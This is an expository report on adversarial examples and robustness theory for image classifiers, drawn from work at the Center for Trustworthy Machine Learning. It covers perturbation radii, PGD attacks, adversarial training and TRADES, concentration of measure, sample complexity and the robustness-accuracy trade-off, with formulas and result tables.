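# Research on adversarial examples and robustness theory at the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

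## The center and the basic terms of robustness research

The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning (CTML) was a research project on the security of machine learning. Its members, computer scientists at six American universities, studied how attackers can fool, corrupt or steal systems that learn from data, and how to defend against them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, gave the project a five-year grant of $9.98 million in October 2018. Part of the center's work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck".

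### Members, money and directions

The grant came from the NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program (SaTC), which calls its center-scale awards "Frontier" awards. Penn State announced that its own Patrick McDaniel would lead the center. The other founding members were Dan Boneh and Percy Liang of Stanford, Kamalika Chaudhuri of the University of California, San Diego, David Evans of the University of Virginia, Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. By June 2022 the Berkeley member was Jacob Steinhardt, according to *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues, 2022), a poster for a meeting of NSF grant holders.

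The center has no single closing date because the NSF funded the universities through separate awards. Penn State's *SaTC* record lists the project as finished on October 31, 2023. HigherGov's *Satc* entry, a commercial copy of federal grant data, shows a further $3.37 million award to Wisconsin under the same project title. That award began in October 2022, and the NSF later extended its end date from September 2024 to September 2026.

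The project had three research directions: attacks on trained models, attacks that corrupt the training data, and the wider security problems of advanced models, including fake content and model theft. This report covers the first.

### Which papers count as the center's

The investigators stayed at their own universities and often wrote with outsiders, so deciding which papers belong to the center requires a rule. A paper counts if an investigator or an investigator's student wrote it during the grant period. The best evidence is a funding acknowledgment.

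Some papers are easy to link to the center. Raghunathan, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2020) name CTML in the acknowledgments of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. The NSF's repository lists the paper under award 2343611, the Wisconsin continuation.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) is a little harder to connect to the center. In it, Chaudhuri and Yao-Yuan Yang, both at UC San Diego, acknowledge three NSF grants, including CNS 1804829, but do not mention the center. That grant is almost certainly San Diego's share of the center's NSF funding. According to UC San Diego's *$10M grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2018), Chaudhuri led the university's part of the project, and the papers NSF lists under the grant include several on robustness that match the known work of Chaudhuri's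 group. One of them, on robust linear classifiers for well-separated data, also appears among the sample results on the center's 2022 poster.

Even then, the center was one of several contributors. Two of the five people who wrote the San Diego paper, Hongyang Zhang and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, worked elsewhere and were not members. The US defense research agency DARPA paid for part of Zhang's time. Credit for a result therefore goes to the people who wrote the paper.

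### Adversarial examples and the perturbation radius

The informal definition of an adversarial example leaves "slightly" undefined. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) would like the altered input to be "imperceptibly similar" to the original, but they note that this is hard to turn into something a computer can check. Most papers instead choose a way to measure the distance between two inputs and set a perturbation radius, written ε, which is the largest distance the attacker may move the input.

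For images, the usual distance is the biggest change to any one pixel value, called the $\ell_\infty$ distance. A color image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. A common radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker can then change each number by up to eight steps in either direction, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

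The limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker may change every number by the full amount at once. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measures 32 by 32 pixels and consists of 3,072 numbers. With up to 17 permitted values for each number, a single photograph can have $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, a count with 3,780 digits, which is far too many to try.

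The radius varies with the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues use 0.1 in some experiments and 0.3 in others. On a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Yang and colleagues use only 0.005, which is little more than one step out of 255.

A distance limit is convenient but leaves out many attacks. An attacker might rotate a picture or put a sticker on a street sign, and Yang and colleagues concede that such limits cover "only a small portion of the space of possible attacks". A distance limit can also allow inputs that could never occur. In records of network traffic, for instance, some features depend on others, so changing one alone may describe impossible traffic. On the center's poster, McDaniel and colleagues report that up to 80% of the adversarial examples from leading attacks broke such rules, and that enforcing the rules restored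 up to 34% of a model's accuracy. Robustness figures for images do not apply to other kinds of data without checking whether the adversarial examples obey the rules of that data.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed change. Yang and colleagues call this second quantity astuteness and write it as

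$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\left[\,g(x')=y \ \text{ for all } x'\in\mathbb{B}(x,\varepsilon)\,\right].$$

Here $g$ is the classifier, $x$ is an input with true label $y$, $\mu$ is the distribution that produces such pairs, and $\mathbb{B}(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. An input counts toward robust accuracy only if $g$ gives the same answer throughout this set and that answer is correct. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything always gives the same answer, but its robust accuracy is only the proportion of inputs that are cats.

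A toy example shows how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose the smallest change that produces a wrong label is known for each of ten test images. Measured in steps of 1/255, these changes are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 15. The zero belongs to an image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack.

| Radius, in steps of 1/255 | Images labeled correctly under every allowed change |
|---|---|
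| 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 |

With a radius of zero the attacker cannot change the image, so the first row gives clean accuracy, which is nine out of ten. At the usual radius of eight steps, only the images with 11 and 15 are still classified correctly under attack, so robust accuracy is two out of ten. The classifier is the same in every row, so a robust accuracy figure is meaningful only when the radius is given with it.

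Zhang and colleagues split the failures into two kinds. Their "natural error" covers inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and their "boundary error" covers inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. Robust error is exactly the sum:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error. In the toy case, at eight steps, this gives 8 = 1 + 7. Boundary error cannot be negative, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

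### How attacks and robust training work

The toy case gave the smallest harmful change for each image. For a real network, researchers have to search for one, and the standard method uses gradients. Ordinary training computes a loss, which measures how badly the network's output fits the true label, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss, using the gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

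The most common version has the name projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs. It starts at the original image, often with a little random noise added, and repeats one update:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathbb{B}(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x'+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'}L(f(x'),y)\right)\right).$$

The term $\nabla_{x'}L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and $f(x')$ is the network's output. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount η. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value more than ε from its original back within that limit. Yang and colleagues take ten steps of size ε/5, which add up to 2ε, enough for a pixel value to move from one limit to the other.

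An attack of this kind can prove that a classifier is fragile at some image, but a failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists. If the attack had found only five of the seven harmful changes in the toy case, the measured robust accuracy would have been four out of ten instead of the true two out of ten. Published robust accuracies based on attacks are therefore upper bounds, and a weak attack makes a defense look better than it is.

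A network's accuracy under attack also depends on what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues trained their own copy of a well-known robust CIFAR-10 network and attacked it with perturbations computed on a different, ordinarily trained network. The copy still labeled 84.39% of the images correctly. The original robust network labeled 47.04% correctly when the attacker could use its gradients.

Adversarial training, the best-known defense, puts the attack inside the training loop. In place of the average loss on the original inputs, it minimizes the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause near each input:

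$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{x'\in\mathbb{B}(x,\varepsilon)} L(f(x'),y)\ \right].$$

The attacker maximizes the loss in the inner problem, which the trainer then minimizes over the weights. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice trainers approximate it with a few steps of PGD. For each batch of images, PGD starts afresh and perturbs the images against the current network, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

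TRADES, the variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced, trains for correct labels on the unaltered inputs and adds a separate penalty whenever the network's output changes between an input and the worst point near it. A weight β sets how much that penalty counts:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in\mathbb{B}(x,\varepsilon)} L(f(x),f(x'))\ \right].$$

### The puzzle around 2019

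Both methods raise robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, Raghunathan and colleagues list an ordinary network with 95.2% clean accuracy and 0.8% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for adversarial training and 84.0% and 55.4% for TRADES. The error rate on ordinary photographs is 16% with TRADES, more than three times the ordinary network's 4.8%.

The weight β makes the exchange visible within one method. Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network again and again, changing only β, with these results in percent:

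| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 99.4 | 91.1 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 99.3 | 94.8 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

On CIFAR-10, each gain in robust accuracy comes with a loss in clean accuracy. The loss is tiny on the handwritten digits, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is probably because the task is easier. So the size of the trade-off depends on the data, which makes it look less like a fixed law.

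The loss of accuracy matters because attacks are rare. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a self-driving car passes ordinary street signs nearly all the time and doctored ones almost never. If robustness reduces accuracy on the ordinary signs, the car's designer may well decide to do without it.

Some researchers thought the trade-off between robustness and accuracy was unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that it exists in one simple setting and called the tension "inherent". Yet people label the altered photographs as easily as the originals, so at least one classifier is both accurate and robust, as Raghunathan and colleagues point out, although no one had managed to train a network that was.

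## Why adversarial examples exist: the shape of the data and the shortage of samples

Researchers at the center pursued two explanations for adversarial examples. David Evans's group asked whether the distribution of images makes adversarial examples unavoidable for every classifier that makes some mistakes. Kamalika Chaudhuri's group, working with Somesh Jha, asked whether learning a robust classifier takes more training data than learning an accurate one.

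### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional distributions, almost all points lie near any set that is not tiny, a property called concentration of measure. This can apply to a classifier's error region, the set of inputs it mislabels. Even if inputs rarely fall in that region, they may lie close enough for an attacker to push them into it.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, set out to measure how far this applies to images. Take a set $\mathcal{E}$ of inputs and enlarge it to $\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon$, which contains every input within distance ε of the set. The concentration function is the smallest probability that the enlarged set can have when the original set has probability at least α:

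$$h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf_{\mathcal{E}}\left\{\,\mu(\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon)\ :\ \mu(\mathcal{E})\ge\alpha\,\right\}.$$

A limit on robustness follows almost at once. Suppose $\mathcal{E}$ is the error region of a classifier whose error rate is at least α. An attacker with radius ε can fool the classifier at an input exactly when some point of $\mathcal{E}$ lies within ε of that input, which means that the input lies in $\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon$. Robust error is therefore $\mu(\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon)$, which is at least $h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon)$. So no classifier with an error rate of α or more can have a robust accuracy above

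$$1-h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon).$$

This ceiling is the intrinsic robustness of the distribution. The argument assumes that small changes never alter an input's true label. It does not constrain a classifier with no errors, because an empty error region stays empty however much one enlarges it. The limit is therefore consistent with the existence of a perfectly robust classifier for data whose classes lie far apart.

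A Gaussian distribution shows how severe the limit can be. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph has, and each number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that a classifier errs exactly when the first number is below −2.33, which happens 1% of the time. An attacker who can move each input a straight-line distance of 2.33 can push every input whose first number is below zero into the error region, raising the error rate from 1% to 50%. That distance is only about 4% of a typical input's length, which is $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$. At twice the distance, about 8% of the length, the attack works on 99% of inputs.

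No other error region of the same size would do better. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, the sets that grow least are half-spaces, which consist of everything on one side of a flat boundary. For this distribution the concentration function is

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\varepsilon\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that one standard Gaussian number falls below $t$. The formula does not contain the dimension, but typical length grows with the square root of the dimension. With only 100 numbers per input, the same radius of 2.33 would be 23% of a typical length, which is hardly a small change.

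### Estimates for real images

Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution or any other known formula, and nobody can search every possible error region. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore estimated probabilities by counting sample images, and they searched only regions of a simple shape. They grouped the training images into clusters, covered the densest clusters with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. Then they enlarged the region by ε and counted the test images inside it. They proved that the estimate from the best region of this shape converges to the true concentration function as the numbers of boxes and images grow together at suitable rates.

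On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that contained 5.94% of the test images, and 18.13% after it was enlarged by a radius of 8/255. A classifier whose errors were exactly the points in the original region would have a robust accuracy of about 82%. They then compared a region of similar size to the clean error of a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained. The network had a clean error of 12.70% and a robust error of 52.96%, while a region with 14.22% of the images grew to only 29.21%. On MNIST with a radius of 0.3, the gap was much smaller. The network's robust error was 10.70%, and the enlarged region contained 8.28% of the images. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is "not the sole reason" for adversarial examples, although the MNIST network seemed to be close to its limit.

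Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) overturned the MNIST conclusion in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* by finding regions that grow more slowly. A region found by search gives only a lower bound on the limit, and a better search may raise that bound. They searched among half-spaces, whose growth is easy to compute exactly because enlarging one only shifts its flat boundary. They looked for directions along which the images vary a lot but a permitted change moves an image only a little.

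For example, a classifier might mislabel only the darkest 5% of photographs. With a radius of 8/255, an attacker can change a photograph's average brightness by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Photographs differ in brightness by much more than that, so few of those above the cut-off are close enough for the attacker to darken them past it.

Prescott and colleagues first checked their method on simulated Gaussian data, for which the right answer is 84.13%. They got 84.18%, while the box method could not find any region that stayed below 100%. On images, the half-spaces also grew much less than the boxes' error regions:

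| Data and radius | Mahloujifar and colleagues: region before and after enlargement | Prescott and colleagues: region before and after enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 radius, the estimated limit on robust accuracy rises from about 82% to 93.7%. This is close to 95%, the robust accuracy a classifier with 5% clean error would have if attacks caused no additional errors. Concentration therefore explains very little of networks' fragility on these datasets.

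### Why the limit may be too generous

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) object that the limit allows for odd classifiers, such as one that errs only on the darkest photographs. The concentration function does not depend on labels, so reassigning every label at random would not change it. In one example, the inputs form two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The slowest-growing error region lies at the far edge of a cluster, where all neighboring inputs have the same label and any sensible learner would classify them correctly, whereas real classifiers make most of their mistakes between the clusters.

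To rule out such artificial regions, they score how ambiguous each image is using CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labeled each CIFAR-10 test image. The score is one minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 60% of people say "cat", 40% say "dog" and the official label is "cat", the score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. The average is below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks got wrong.

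Zhang and Evans then searched only for error regions with an average score of at least 0.17. For classifiers with about 8% clean error, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at radius 8/255 from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, so its robust error was 34 points. On these estimates, 8 of those points come from clean error, 2 from concentration and 8 from the ambiguity of the images, while 16 remain unexplained.

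The 82% limit is uncertain because it too comes from a search, and a better search showed that the earlier 82% limit for CIFAR-10 was far too low. The newer limit also applies only to classifiers whose mistakes fall on images as ambiguous as those that current networks get wrong. The objection to the older limit still holds, since a limit that only a bizarre classifier could reach is a poor guide to what training can achieve.

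### Too few samples

The unexplained part could come from a shortage of training data. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) asked how many examples a learner needs to find a perfectly robust classifier when one exists. They considered linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the input's values with a threshold and so have a flat decision boundary. Below, $d$ is the number of values in each input, $n$ is the number of training examples and $r$ is the perturbation radius.

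In their setting, some flat boundary has every example on the correct side and at least $r$ away. The aspect ratio ρ is the diameter of the data divided by the margin, which is the largest distance that a flat boundary can keep from all examples. For any ρ above 20, any learner that produces a linear classifier and any $n$, there is a distribution with aspect ratio at most ρ on which

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{robust error}]\ \ge\ \frac{c\,d}{n}.$$

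On every distribution of this kind, however, a standard method that puts the boundary as far as possible from both classes has

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{clean error}]\ \le\ \frac{c'\rho^2}{n}.$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are unspecified positive constants. If ρ stays fixed while the dimension grows, clean error is of order $1/n$ and robust error is of order $d/n$.

The proof uses hard distributions that place the data on $d$ parallel line segments. The lower part of each segment belongs to one class and the upper part to the other, with a wide gap between them at a slightly different height on each segment. Because the gaps are wide, many flat boundaries pass through all of them, and each is perfectly accurate. Only one boundary is also perfectly robust. The ends of every gap lie almost exactly $r$ from it, so a small tilt leaves some examples within the attacker's reach. The learner therefore needs to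 see examples near the margin to find this boundary.

The learner therefore has to locate the ends of all $d$ gaps. If $n$ examples are spread over $d$ segments, each segment gets about $n/d$ examples, and the one nearest the end of a gap is typically about $d/n$ of the segment's length away from it. The robust error comes from the resulting uncertainty about where the gaps end.

CIFAR-10's dimensions illustrate the sizes involved, though a flat boundary cannot separate its classes and the theorem does not apply to it directly. With $d=3{,}072$ and $n=50{,}000$, $d/n$ is 6.1% and $1/n$ is 0.002%, a ratio of 3,072. This exaggerates the gap, because the bound on clean error also contains $\rho^2$. At the smallest aspect ratio that the theorem covers, $\rho^2$ is about 400 and $\rho^2/n$ is 0.8%, so $d/n$ is less than eight times as large. The unknown constants could make the gap larger or smaller.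 The theorem shows how the two errors scale but does not predict their values for any particular dataset.

Earlier proofs that robustness needs more data mostly dealt with overlapping classes, such as two Gaussian clusters, where even the best possible robust classifier makes more errors than the best ordinary one. In this result, the best classifier makes no ordinary or adversarial errors, and the extra data is needed to find it.

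The cost disappears when the classes have room to spare. Suppose a flat boundary keeps a distance of $r+\gamma$ from every example instead of just $r$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a simple form of adversarial training then has an expected robust error of order

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\gamma^2 n},$$

where Δ is the diameter of the input space. Because the classifier is linear, their algorithm can find the worst permitted change to each training example exactly. The bound does not contain $d$, although inputs with more numbers may have a larger diameter. As γ shrinks toward zero the bound becomes useless, which fits with the hard distributions, whose examples leave no spare margin. How much data robustness requires thus depends heavily on how far the gap between classes exceeds what the attacker can cross.

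### When more data does not help

Some learning methods remain vulnerable to adversarial examples even with unlimited training data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) showed this for nearest-neighbor classifiers in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, before the center's grant began. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives an input the majority label among the $k$ closest training examples. Suppose that a random 5% of all labels are wrong. With $k=1$ and unlimited data, the classifier agrees with the label of a new example 90.5% of the time, but its robust accuracy falls to zero. As the data become denser, every input has a mislabeled example very close to it, and the attacker only has to move the input there. The same happens for any fixed $k$, because with enough data there will be $k$ mislabeled examples close together near every input.

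If $k$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, the classifier becomes as robust as the most accurate possible classifier. But for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples, this expression is about 41,000. Wang and colleagues consider such values of $k$ impractical and instead propose deleting training examples that lie close to examples with a different label.

Clean labels and well-separated classes do not guarantee robustness either. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example with inputs on a line. One class lies between 0 and 0.25, the other between 0.5 and 1, and both are equally common. A histogram classifier divides the line into cells and takes a majority vote in each. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 is empty, so it gets a default label, which in this example is the upper class's label. The classifier makes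 no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.1 can push everything between 0.15 and 0.25 into the empty cell. Robust accuracy is therefore 80%, however many examples the learner sees.

On the same data, the nearest-neighbor classifier would split the empty space down the middle and approach perfect robustness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that it approaches perfect robustness on all data whose classes lie more than $2r$ apart. For methods like these, they attribute most adversarial examples to the training algorithms, which decades of research had selected for accuracy alone.

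### A rival account: superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a more recent explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which it can do by giving features overlapping directions. This arrangement is called superposition. Each active feature then slightly activates the others. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features a little at once, and the combined interference may be enough to change the network's answer.

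They tested this in small networks that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and became easier to attack, apart from a dip at one arrangement of the features. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image network of realistic size, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only indirectly. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rebuilds a network's internal activity from a few features at a time. It worked better on robust networks, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition.

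That evidence is suggestive, but adversarial training changes many other things in a network, so less superposition could be a side effect of robustness. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses experiments on toy models and vision transformers to support the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples. It does not show that superposition is necessary. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), also notes that the evidence in trained networks relies on proxies.

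If a shortage of samples is the main cause of adversarial examples, more data should eventually remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But Gorton and Lewis expect the trade-off to be unavoidable if superposition is the main cause, because removing superposition also reduces a network's capacity.

Two experiments could separate the two explanations. One would train the same network on more and more examples and check whether robust accuracy approaches the estimated limit while superposition stays constant. The other would reduce superposition while keeping the training data and clean accuracy fixed, but as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, nobody yet has a way to do this in a realistic network. Superposition cannot be the cause of every adversarial example, though, because a linear classifier and a histogram have no hidden features that could overlap, and both can be fragile on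 well-separated data.

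## Separated classes and local Lipschitzness: the 2020 study of the trade-off

The claim that robustness must reduce accuracy is based largely on a distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In 2020, Yang and colleagues responded that real image datasets differ from this distribution because their classes are far apart, and concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

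### A distribution with a proven trade-off

Each input in the construction has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is only weakly correlated with the label. It follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the average of the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with a radius of $2\eta=0.06$ can shift every weak feature toward the wrong class, making the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the first feature from +1 into −1, but that feature matches the label only 95% of the time.

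Tsipras and colleagues proved that no other classifier avoids the problem. If the clean error is δ and the radius is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

To see why, take inputs whose first feature is +1 and whose weak features center on −η. Without an attack, 5% of inputs labeled −1 have this form. An attacker can also produce it by altering the 95% of inputs labeled +1 whose first feature is correct. The classifier cannot distinguish the two groups. If it predicts +1, it misclassifies the unaltered inputs and correctly classifies the altered ones, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. Other combinations of features allow less.

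The bound holds for any number of training examples. In experiments on real images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it on the full datasets. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that this drop in accuracy "may in fact be an inevitable consequence" of the two goals.

### How far apart the classes lie

A distribution is r-separated if any two examples of different classes lie at least $2r$ apart. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, using the largest change to any one pixel value. The smallest distances were:

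| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε, as a robust classifier requires. Yang and colleagues first set aside a few bad examples. They dropped three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, and in Restricted ImageNet they found three photographs that each appeared twice, labeled once as a cat and once as a dog.

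This separation is easier to satisfy than it sounds. A distance of 0.212 means two CIFAR-10 images differ by at least 54 steps out of 255 in at least one of their 3,072 numbers, so a difference in a single pixel is enough. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distances fell only to 0.125 and 0.098, still above 2ε = 0.062. The randomly labeled images are therefore separated too, even though random labels can't be predicted.

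### A perfectly robust classifier

The theorem concerns functions $f$ that have one output for each class. Such a function is $L$-locally Lipschitz at radius $r$ around $x$ if, for every class $i$ and every $x'$ within distance $r$ of $x$,

$$|f_i(x)-f_i(x')|\ \le\ L\cdot\mathrm{dist}(x,x').$$

A small $L$ means that the outputs change slowly near $x$. Yang and colleagues proved that for any r-separated distribution there is a function with $L=1/r$ whose classifier has 100% robust accuracy at radius $r$. They used the distance to each class:

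$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)})}{r}.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all possible inputs of class $i$, and the classifier picks the class with the smallest output.

The proof starts from an input of class $y$, where the output $f_y$ is 0 and every other output is at least 2 because the other classes are at least $2r$ away. Moving the input by at most $r$ changes its distance to any class by at most $r$, and therefore each output by at most 1. After the move, $f_y is at most 1 and the others are at least 1. A tie is possible only if the attacker moves the input by the full $r$.

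Suppose class A is the single point 0 on a line and class B is the point 1, so that $r=0.5$. At 0, the outputs are 0 for A and 2 for B. If an attacker moves the input to 0.4, the outputs become 0.8 and 1.2, and the answer is still A because its output is lower. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.05 also labels both points correctly, but an attacker can change its answer with a much smaller move.

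The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed does not meet the theorem's condition. Normal distributions extend over all values, so its two classes overlap. Their attacker is also stronger. Its radius is at least the distance between the class means on each weak feature, while the theorem allows only half the distance between classes.

The concentration limits on intrinsic robustness are consistent with the theorem because the distance-based classifier makes no errors. The limits still apply to a trained network that mislabels some inputs, even if the classes are separated.

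### What the trained networks did

To find out why training falls short of the theorem, Yang and colleagues compared several methods on the same kind of network. They estimated local Lipschitzness by searching near each test image for the steepest change in the outputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x'\in\mathbb{B}(x_i,\varepsilon)}\frac{\lVert f(x_i)-f(x')\rVert_1}{\lVert x_i-x'\rVert_\infty}.$$

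The numerator adds up the changes in all outputs, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. Lower values mean a smoother network. The comparison included gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels, and locally linear regularization, which penalizes a loss that curves near the input. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with accuracies in percent and generalization gaps in percentage points:

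| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz estimate | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 | 6.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 | 14.16 | 3.94 |
| Locally linear regularization | 91.44 | 22.05 | 94.68 | 8.56 | 4.50 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 | 16.33 | 49.94 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 | 14.47 | 42.65 |

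The most informative result is the gap between adversarial training's robust accuracy on training images, about 93%, and on test images, only 44%. The network had enough capacity to be robust on 50,000 photographs at once, but its robustness did not carry over to new ones. Yang and colleagues therefore blamed current training methods, which either fail to make networks smooth or generalize poorly.

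Smoothness and robustness are less closely linked than this diagnosis implies. Gradient regularization produced one network that was almost as smooth as an adversarially trained one but had half its robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, gradient regularization produced a smoother network than TRADES with β = 1 (a Lipschitz estimate of 887 against 2,145), but one with lower robust accuracy (62.1% against 79.9%). A possible reason is that the theorem's proof requires both slowly changing outputs and a wide gap between the right class's output and the rest. The Lipschitz estimate measures only how fast the outputs change, so it would be zero even for a constant function, which cannot tell classes apart.

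Yang and colleagues also write that ordinary training and the two regularization methods "generalize much better" than the robust methods. This is doubtful for gradient regularization, whose clean gap is about the same as that of TRADES. Gradient regularization has a small robust gap because it reached only 25% robust accuracy even on the training images.

They then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. On CIFAR-10 the effects were mixed:

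| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 → 84.69 | 48.58 → 52.32 | 13.05 → 8.13 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 → 85.20 | 43.51 → 43.07 | 26.23 → 31.59 |

Dropout clearly helped TRADES, but it made adversarially trained networks less smooth and slightly less robust. This contradicts the claim in one of the paper's summaries that dropout made the networks smoother under all methods. The robust gap of TRADES shrank by 16 points, but only 4 of these came from better test results and the other 12 from lower robust accuracy on the training images. The gains were larger on SVHN, where the robust accuracy of adversarial training rose from 54.17% to 57.90%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of half a point may be due to chance.

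Even with dropout, TRADES was 9 points less accurate than ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images. The gap was much smaller on Restricted ImageNet and MNIST. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy and gained 72 points of robust accuracy. On MNIST with β = 6, the larger of two networks lost no clean accuracy, while the smaller one lost 1.7 points.

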